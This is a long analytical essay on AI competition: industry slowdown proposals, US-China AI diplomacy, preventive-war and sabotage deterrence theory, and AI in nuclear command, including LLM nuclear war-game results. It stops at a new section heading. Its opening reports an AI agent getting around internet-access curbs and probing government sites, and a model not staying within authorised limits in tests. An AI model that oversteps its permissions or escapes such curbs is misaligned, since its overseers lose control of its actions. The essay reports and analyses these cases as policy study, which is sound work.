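OpenAI went further in late September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the company stopped the affected training run and said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or operation in which they use tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September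 2026) adds that training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards. Because this pause had no set end date, it could set OpenAI back much more than the August one.

A few days later, Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is the opposite of what a simple race model predicts, but OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it still had a very strong model to offer. An unreliable agent is also hard to sell, so OpenAI may have had both commercial and safety reasons for the delay.

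Investors do not seem to have been scared off. The target valuation reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, September 2026) is well above OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. The report appeared the day after the news about GPT-6.1. The talks presumably began before that news, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that a few weeks of caution ruins a leading company.

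### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also feared that a group of agents that behaved as badly as those in the recent incidents, but were more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

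He thinks that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models, by contrast, are worth studying. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He does not want to halt training. His plan has three steps:

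1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can inspect training as well as finished models, check that the company keeps its promises, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
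3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Evaluators could make a later slowdown possible by letting each company know whether its rivals were holding back, but they do not slow development themselves.

Rivals were mostly receptive to the plan. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, promised to accept evaluators too, and saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk posted "Dario is right", though Outlook India notes that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Mark Zuckerberg was less supportive. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch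 Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and gave Meta's own delay as an example.

"Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of a public letter that Amodei's essay links to. Signing a letter or praising an essay takes no time away from development, so neither is as good a sign of restraint as halting a training run. Companies risk more by admitting evaluators, who could see trade secrets and embarrassing failures.

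David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei quoted in The Indian Express, argues that a company that fears superintelligence can decline to build it, and that demanding regulation first looks like blackmail. He is right that a company can slow down on its own, but it would lose ground to rivals that continued, and in Gan's model a lone slowdown reduces the danger much less than a rule for everyone.

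Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, compares the plan to a cartel. An agreement between market leaders to limit progress could protect their position and keep newcomers out, even if every leader sincerely feared a disaster. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself for much the same reason. This is an objection to companies setting the limits, and it doesn't settle whether there should be any. A public authority could set the pace without letting the leading companies write the rules.

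### The White House accord

The American government has so far chosen not to be that authority. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026).

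At about the same time, Trump ruled out holding the industry back, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026). The two positions are compatible because the accord covers how companies supervise themselves, not how fast they develop AI. External auditors could still be useful, for the same reason as Amodei's evaluators. But a company that left the accord would face no legal penalty, so the accord would probably not hold in a prisoner's dilemma.

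### Export controls and the US–China dialogue

The clearest action either government has taken against the other is America's restriction of chip sales to China, under three successive administrations. Training and running advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The gap between the two countries' models is much narrower, with estimates putting American ones at least several months ahead. Anthropic says this is because Chinese laboratories are talented, find loopholes in the controls, and train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation.

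The controls are still changing. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. Yet Trump has reportedly put off tougher limits, and suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. The US government is divided over these controls, so staying ahead in AI is probably not its top priority.

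Meanwhile, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported. China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

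The channel may take time to build. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

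Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before the next summit, to be held in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to help the two countries prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and alert each other to serious incidents. After the meeting, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chinese state media gave a more general account. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control.

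The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the summit, and the new chip rule took effect the same day. Xi and Trump may next meet in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would do little to slow a race, because accident reports do not show whether the other side is holding back. The statement on military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI, so both countries could honour it and still develop more capable models as fast as they liked.

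### Are the two states racing to AGI?

*Against racing to AGI* argued in July 2025 that states were not racing. It defined a state as racing if its main aim in decisions about advanced AI is to reach AGI first. Such a state avoids anything that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals' developers. As evidence against a race, the paper said that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many of the best models were open-weight, meaning that anyone could download them. It also cited a 2025 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no sign in China's public rhetoric or the available evidence on investment that it was pursuing AGI in this way.

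Some of this has changed. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories now seem to keep their best models to themselves. Trump refuses to slow American companies, and his government restricts the chips that China can buy, which together look a lot like the two halves of the definition of a race. The 2025 US AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. But both policies could have other motives, such as economic growth and ordinary military caution. Most of the money also still seems to come from companies. China's AI+ programme focuses on spreading AI through the economy, which a government might want even if it didn't expect AGI.

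The United States has moved closer to meeting the definition of a race since 2025, while the case that China is racing to AGI remains weak. There is clearly competition in AI more broadly. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects a continuing contest instead.

The distinction matters because a false belief in a race could start one. If American leaders think that China is racing, they may speed up, and China may then respond in kind. After *Against racing to AGI* corrects the payoffs that supporters of racing assume, one country's payoffs are:

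| Its choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but in this table racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on the paper's further claim that a country can influence its rival's choice. Suppose the rival races with probability p if the country races, and with probability q if it holds back. Racing is then worth 3 − 2p and holding back 3 − 3q, so restraint is better only if q is less than two-thirds of p. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, restraint is better as long as it brings the rival's chance of racing below two-thirds. If the country's choice doesn't affect the rival's, restraint is never better.

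The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes by preference, and a worse disaster would change them. If mutual racing were worse than losing to a rival, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that was certain to race. The paper takes no position on this case. It argues that no rival is certain to race whatever happens, and that agreements, verification and sanctions could make racing less likely.

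The case for democracies staying ahead in AI does not depend on China racing to AGI. Anthropic makes this case at length, though it has an interest in doing so because the policies it recommends would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Dictatorships have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people can refuse, but AI could do the work without them. New capabilities in hacking or directing drone swarms could also reach an army within weeks, so even a short lead might matter in a conflict. The company asks what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help.

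Anthropic's argument about safety is perhaps its strongest. It concedes that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate, and concludes that the United States should widen its lead. It thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would leave room for caution and make China more willing to negotiate on safety. Someone who cared only about avoiding an AI disaster might also want such a lead.

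However, a lead is hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* notes that AI companies generally reach only level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of security, where level 5 is enough to stop the most determined state. A government that fell behind could steal the leading model. Attempts to extend the lead may also convince China that it has to race. An American company with a lead over China would still have to compete with its American rivals. Anthropic could be two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory but only weeks ahead of OpenAI, and its own policy would then not require it to pause.

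This is why Amodei's plan puts coordination among companies in democratic countries before a global agreement, though he says the steps may overlap. Those companies' lead over China could in principle give them time to slow down. But he hopes to gain a year or two, and the current lead may be only several months. If the lead doesn't grow, China would catch up during a slowdown that long unless it slowed down too.

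## Could rivalry over AI start a war between great powers?

A state that is losing an AI race could start a preventive war, attacking its rival now because it expects to be weaker later. No great power has fought over AI so far, so the case for worrying rests mainly on a general theory of war and on guesses about what advanced AI could do for an army. Earlier shifts in power offer some evidence about both.

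### The commitment problem

War harms both sides, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to divide the stakes accordingly without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that states hide their strength and bluff about their willingness to fight, so they misjudge each other. Another is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even if neither side misjudges anything. A rising state would like to promise to be generous later in return for peace now, but nobody can enforce the promise, and the rising state will gain by breaking it once it is stronger. The declining state can foresee this and may prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

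Suppose two states divide a stake worth 1 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. The whole stake is then worth 10 today. A war would settle ownership for good and cost each side 0.1 a year, or 1 in total. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning now, but only a 20% chance from next year, when its rival's AI will have improved. War now is worth

0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.0

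If it waits, the most it can receive this year is the whole stake, worth 1. A war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.0 to it, so a rival that demands all it can will leave it with just that. Waiting is then worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9

and war pays. If the declining state's chance falls only to 45%, a war next year would be worth 3.5, so waiting can be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 and war does not pay. The dividing line is at about 43%. In general, Fearon finds that the declining state attacks if

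δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the yearly discount factor (0.9 here) and c is the declining state's total cost of war. The left side is 0.22 in the first case and −0.005 in the second, while the right side is 0.01 in both.

A rising state might not demand all it can. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out the most it could credibly promise the other state. The rising state would never accept less than it could get by fighting, which next year is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, so it can credibly promise at most 3 of the 10. For the other state, waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, still less than the 4.0 it would get from war now. The table compares the two assumptions about the rising state, and war now is worth 4.0 in every row.

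| Declining state's chance next year | Waiting, if the rival demands all it can | Waiting, if the rival offers all it credibly can |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| 30% | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 20% | 1.90 | 3.70 |

At 30%, peace depends on how generous the declining state expects its rival to be. Below about 23%, no credible promise is enough to keep the peace. Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the stake after each side has received what it could get from a war.

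The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the fall from 50% to 20% came in six yearly steps of 5 points, waiting could be worth more than war in each of those years, even if the rival demanded as much as it could. Each year's loss would be small enough for the rival to compensate for it immediately, so no one would have to trust a promise about the distant future.

The declining state may have reason to fight now even if it isn't sure that the shift is coming. Suppose its chance of winning might drop to 20% next year, and will otherwise stay at 50%. Against a rival that demands all it can, the state does better by fighting now once the probability of that drop exceeds about 22%. Fighting is less attractive when war is more destructive. If each side lost more than 0.4 a year from war instead of 0.1, the declining state could do better by keeping the stake for one last year and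 then losing all of it than by fighting. A nuclear war would presumably be far more destructive than that.

### What earlier shifts in power show

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing army, which made them more willing to risk a general war. They feared a Russian invasion less than the peace they would have to accept later, when a stronger Russia could do as it liked in the Balkans. Russia could not have reassured them, because nobody would have believed a promise of restraint. Yet German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive probably led to war only in combination with bluff and misjudgement. Jack Levy, another political scientist, argues that preventive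 motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

Taylor's claim is also only about wars, and a fair test would include shifts in power that passed peacefully, such as the nuclear programmes of the Soviet Union and China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall that people considered preventive strikes on both countries. Nobody carried them out, and both countries built large arsenals. Few inventions have changed the balance of power as abruptly as the atomic bomb, so this is fairly strong evidence that even a big, visible shift need not lead to war.

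States have sometimes reduced the danger of war by sharing their gains. In the old European balance of power, a state that won territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too, so that they had less reason to attack. A country that led in AI could do something similar by sharing models or chips. America's export controls do the opposite, and if they work, they increase the shift in power that China has to fear.

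In the worked example, war settles the matter permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the standard theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially relevant to a war over AI, because missiles can destroy data centres, but the engineers would still know how to build new ones and their government would have a new reason to hurry. If an attack only postponed the rival's advance, it would be worth less than 4.0.

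### Would AI give one state a decisive military advantage?

The theory predicts war only if AI causes a large, rapid shift in power. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the extreme case, a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination".

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI could give great powers a reason to go to war. AI systems that do AI research without human help could improve themselves so quickly that they would turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The state that controlled it would be the only one with superhuman AI scientists and engineers, which could design missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than anyone could respond. That state might even be able to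 disarm a nuclear rival.

Nobody has observed any of the later steps. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, but these plans don't show how far or how fast the research would then advance. Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, note that the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems are probably only months apart, but the argument is about a lead that would grow suddenly after research was automated. A better reason for doubt is that armies would still have to test, manufacture and deploy whatever the AI invented and train people to use it, which would give a rival time to respond.

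Military technology also spreads. Lawfare argues that even before the digital era, weapons developed in one country soon reached others able to build them, and that AI will spread faster because software is easy to copy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon in which countries put AI to use across their economies. If this is right, the shift would be more like six small steps than one large one, and the commitment problem would be much milder.

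Research on particular military uses of AI also suggests that it would give a country less than domination. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) advises the American military to look for ways to use AI to field more weapons, deceive the enemy, leave more decisions to junior commanders and withstand cyberattacks. These could be considerable advantages, but an opponent can pursue all of them too. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a rival that has nuclear weapons.

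The evidence for a decisive advantage is therefore weak, but leaders act on what they believe, and in the example a 22% chance of a large shift was enough. Karl Mueller of RAND applies this point to AI in another chapter of the same book, arguing that fear that a rival is about to gain the ability to disarm its enemies could motivate an attack even if the ability is a fantasy.

Two other contributors disagree about how to reduce this danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which states can only guess at each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues that haste is already making developers careless. Kreps is surely right that openness would help, since it would correct mistaken fears. But a faster race would make each year's shift in power larger, which is what causes the war in Fearon's model, and competitors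 in a hurry have little reason to be open.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

A state that feared its rival's AI project could try to sabotage it without starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to do this, and they base a strategy on that expectation. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's summary, describes cyberattacks on data centres, or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that trains the most advanced models. If every great power can sabotage the others' projects, none can expect a bid for superintelligence to succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack in the Cold War.

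They recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate from mild interference to serious attacks, so that a rival can recognise a warning. They also want states to let rivals see more of what they are doing, avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects, and place data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. In the worked example, sabotage could keep the declining state's chance of winning near 50%, with much smaller losses than a war would bring.

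The plan depends on knowing when to act. Large data centres are easy to see, but outsiders cannot tell what the computers are working on. Jason Ross Arnold, one of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer, worries that a sudden jump in capability could take rivals by surprise, and David Abecassis thinks self-improving AI might make such a jump in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years and that inspections could help states see what their rivals are doing. They add that poor visibility is a danger in a race to superintelligence whatever strategy states adopt. That is true, but a state that has promised to attack based on its intelligence will do more damage when that intelligence is wrong.

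Critics also complain that the strategy has no clear red line that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation entirely on their own. They also argue that a vague line can work. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on essential infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout. Automation of research is a matter of degree, and companies hand over more of the work every month, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether one of them had crossed the line.

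Data centres may become harder to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most laboratories is poor. But a developer could spread its computing over many sites. Some might be in other countries, where Chinese companies already use American chips, so an attack could harm a neutral state. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if states protected their projects against quieter kinds of sabotage, the only remaining threat would be missile attacks, which are much closer to war.

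Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection takes money and time away from research, and that a state that insisted on protection would reveal its aggressive intentions. But a company also has innocent reasons to protect its models, since thieves and terrorists might want them. The strategy needs projects that are safe from criminals but open to attack by foreign governments, and it is hard to see how anyone would build one.

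Nuclear deterrence works because the victim can strike back, but a victim of sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that this doesn't matter because sabotage protects the saboteur by stopping the project. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran cannot do as much harm to the United States as China could. A great power that lost a data centre worth billions of dollars might well guess who was responsible and retaliate elsewhere, and nothing in the strategy prevents this.

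The threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a state which abandons its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still slow the project and push it towards safer methods. They add that a rival that persisted would have proved its hostility, and other states could then consider "sober next steps". Those steps would presumably be worse than sabotage, and the strategy is meant to avoid them. Hendrycks and Khoja also acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

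The best argument for the proposal is that states may try sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and that discussing it beforehand is better than improvising. Spies and military hackers already prepare for such work. But this argument supports the plan's measures for communication and inspection more than its threat of sabotage.

Researchers at RAND have suggested ways to make an attack less tempting without threatening one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against whatever military uses of AI its rivals find. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience addresses the commitment problem directly. If a state could ensure that a rival's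 breakthrough would reduce its own chance of winning a war only to 45%, it would not have to rely on the rival's promises. This is difficult because nobody knows which breakthrough to prepare for.

### Six ways AI could cause a war

The commitment problem is only one route to war. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND describe six:

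- AI makes a state stronger, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Leaders who fear that AI will make a rival stronger attack first.
- AI reduces the human and material cost of fighting, so aggression looks cheaper.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a conflict abroad to distract an angry public.
- A military AI system malfunctions or escapes control and takes an action that starts or worsens a crisis.
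- AI systems that advise leaders give them false information or overly aggressive recommendations.

Some of these causes of war could reinforce each other. When war would bring smaller losses, there is less room for a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, so bad advice becomes more dangerous. An accident that might lead to an apology in a quiet year could start a war if one side already believed that time was running out. Keeping people involved in military decisions would help mostly against accidents and bad advice. It would not stop a leader who calmly decides that it is better to fight now than later.

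The RAND researchers think none of the six routes is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures add further protection. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the commitment problem to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it. The two conclusions are closer than they sound, because the essay is about the approach of a single overwhelming technology, which most of RAND's routes don't depend on, and because even an unlikely war is a significant risk when it would be between nuclear powers.

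Nuclear deterrence is the most important of RAND's three reasons for doubt, because it can make war a losing choice even for a state that expects to lose everything else by waiting. But superintelligence might remove that protection, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. The other two reasons are weaker. Leaders formed their habit of managing crises in a world where waiting was usually safe, and they might abandon it if they believed that waiting meant permanent defeat. Human oversight is little help if the overseers depend on the AI that is misleading them.

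## Could AI bring about a nuclear war?

Nuclear deterrence is perhaps the best reason to doubt that rivalry over AI would cause a war between great powers. It works best when leaders can trust their warning systems, have time to think, receive sound advice and know that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. AI could weaken each of these conditions, even if no country ever lets it launch nuclear weapons.

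### From a warning to a launch

Nuclear command and control is the chain of people and machines through which a government learns of an attack and orders a nuclear strike. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track objects flying towards the country. Officers at a warning centre judge whether the signals come from a real attack. If they think so, they alert the country's leader, who consults advisers and chooses a response. A coded order to strike goes to the crews of missiles, submarines or bombers, who check that it is genuine before carrying it out. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner, so the leader may have only a few minutes to decide.

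AI could help with any of this work, but governments keep most of the details secret. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) says that nuclear-armed states are rapidly bringing AI into their nuclear operations. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." But he adds that armed forces already use such models to support decisions, and he expects them to do so more.

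Some automation is much older than today's AI. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which may still be active in some form. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it treated the leaders as dead and passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

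### False warnings

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Its satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the computer was wrong because five missiles made little sense as the start of a nuclear war and the ground radars showed nothing. He did not report an attack. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says that reporting one could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. Retaliation would not have been automatic, because those leaders would still have had to believe the report.

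A good AI system might have spared Petrov the decision by comparing the satellite and radar data within seconds and showing that they disagreed. Many false alarms come from people or simple programs misreading ambiguous data, and the main argument that AI could make nuclear war less likely is that it could catch such mistakes. AI might also find weaknesses in a country's own command system before an enemy does. Schwartz and Horowitz note that faster processing helps less against a rival with a small arsenal, because there is less data to sort through.

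However, machine learning needs examples, and there are almost none of nuclear attacks. The training data might also lack events such as unusual sunlight. Operators may be unable to find out why the system raised an alarm, but they might believe it anyway because people tend to trust computers too much, which is known as automation bias.

An invented example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, and officers wrongly believe one false alarm in 100. AI then makes false alarms ten times rarer. If officers come to trust the system so much that they believe one false alarm in ten, the danger is the same as before.

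The officers would have good reason to trust the improved system more. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, and the original system detects 99% of real attacks, an alarm has only a 1% chance of being real. With the improved system, this rises to 9%, but 91% of alarms would still be false.

An alarm is more likely to be real during a crisis. If the daily chance of an attack rises to one in 1,000, an alarm from the original system is 91% likely to be real. Petrov's scepticism would then be much harder to justify, but about one alarm in 11 would still be false. AI could therefore do the most good by reducing false alarms during crises, but its mistakes would also be most dangerous then, and designers can't easily test it under those conditions.

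### Less time to decide

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast says the case for AI here is speed. AI can separate signals from noise faster than people can, and offer the president a list of possible responses. If AI cuts the time analysts need to assess an attack from five minutes to two, the president has three more minutes to think.

But a government might use those minutes to act sooner rather than give its leader more time, especially if it thinks its rival is doing the same. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles also shorten the warning. A few scholars have proposed that the United States build its own Dead Hand so that it could retaliate even after a surprise attack on its leadership.

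Automated systems can also act so fast that people lose control of a crisis. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Schwartz and Horowitz use this as a warning, because a bombed city can't recover from such a mistake the way a market can. The comparison fits conventional fighting better than a nuclear launch, because a person still has to order a nuclear strike, while no trader had to approve each sale. But automated weapons could escalate a battle so quickly that it is already close to nuclear war when leaders first hear of the crisis.

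Leaders have the most time to check whether a warning is real if they don't need to launch before the enemy's missiles land. A country can wait that long if it is confident its weapons would survive.

### Advice that leans towards force

In a future crisis, leaders might get advice from a language model, or from an official who has asked one for options. Several experiments have put models in this role.

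In the largest crisis game so far, Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The action could differ from the announced intention. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more violent than intended, and only the side responsible knew that it was an accident.

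The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Each model played 12 games against its two rivals and one against itself, which counts twice because it played both sides, so the shares are out of 14.

| Model | Tactical nuclear level or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Full-scale nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
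| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how reckless GPT-5.2 was. It reached full-scale war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action, which an accident then escalated. Gemini chose full-scale war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which, according to the instructions, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. Claude was more careful in the same scenario. It noted significant gaps in the intelligence about an imminent attack and began by pulling its forces back.

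No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9% of actions. Threats seldom worked, as opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after a model took an action at any nuclear level.

GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six out of eight games. Payne suggests that training gave the model a strong preference for restraint, but that this preference no longer held when the alternative was certain defeat. He can't confirm this without access to the training. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole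 change.

### What the "95%" means

The press mostly reported one number from Payne's study, 95%, but used it to describe different things. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers in its headline to signals such as putting nuclear forces on alert. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* refers to actual explosions. In Payne's paper, both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games (20 of 21), and at least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in the same number of games.

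A few of the 20 games counted in the second figure might have involved no deliberate nuclear strike. Payne counts every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards as tactical use, but two of the higher options are only threats to attack cities. His counts of full-scale war include accidents, so his counts of tactical use probably do too.

The 95% figure is also a share of games, and a game could last 40 turns. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is wrong if it means 95% of their decisions. By Payne's count, the models chose an action at the tactical level or above 28 times before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also done so on the last turn of every game, the total would be about 70 of roughly 650 choices, or 11%.

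The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more violent action usually gained territory, and a big enough gain won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but the score didn't count dead civilians. A model that attacked its opponent's capital could win outright, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched full-scale attacks in the same turn. One leader's profile also included a high tolerance for risk. In such a game, escalation may show that a model understood the rules, and GPT-5.2's restraint in the games without deadlines was a losing strategy.

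Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. His paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

### A test without a score

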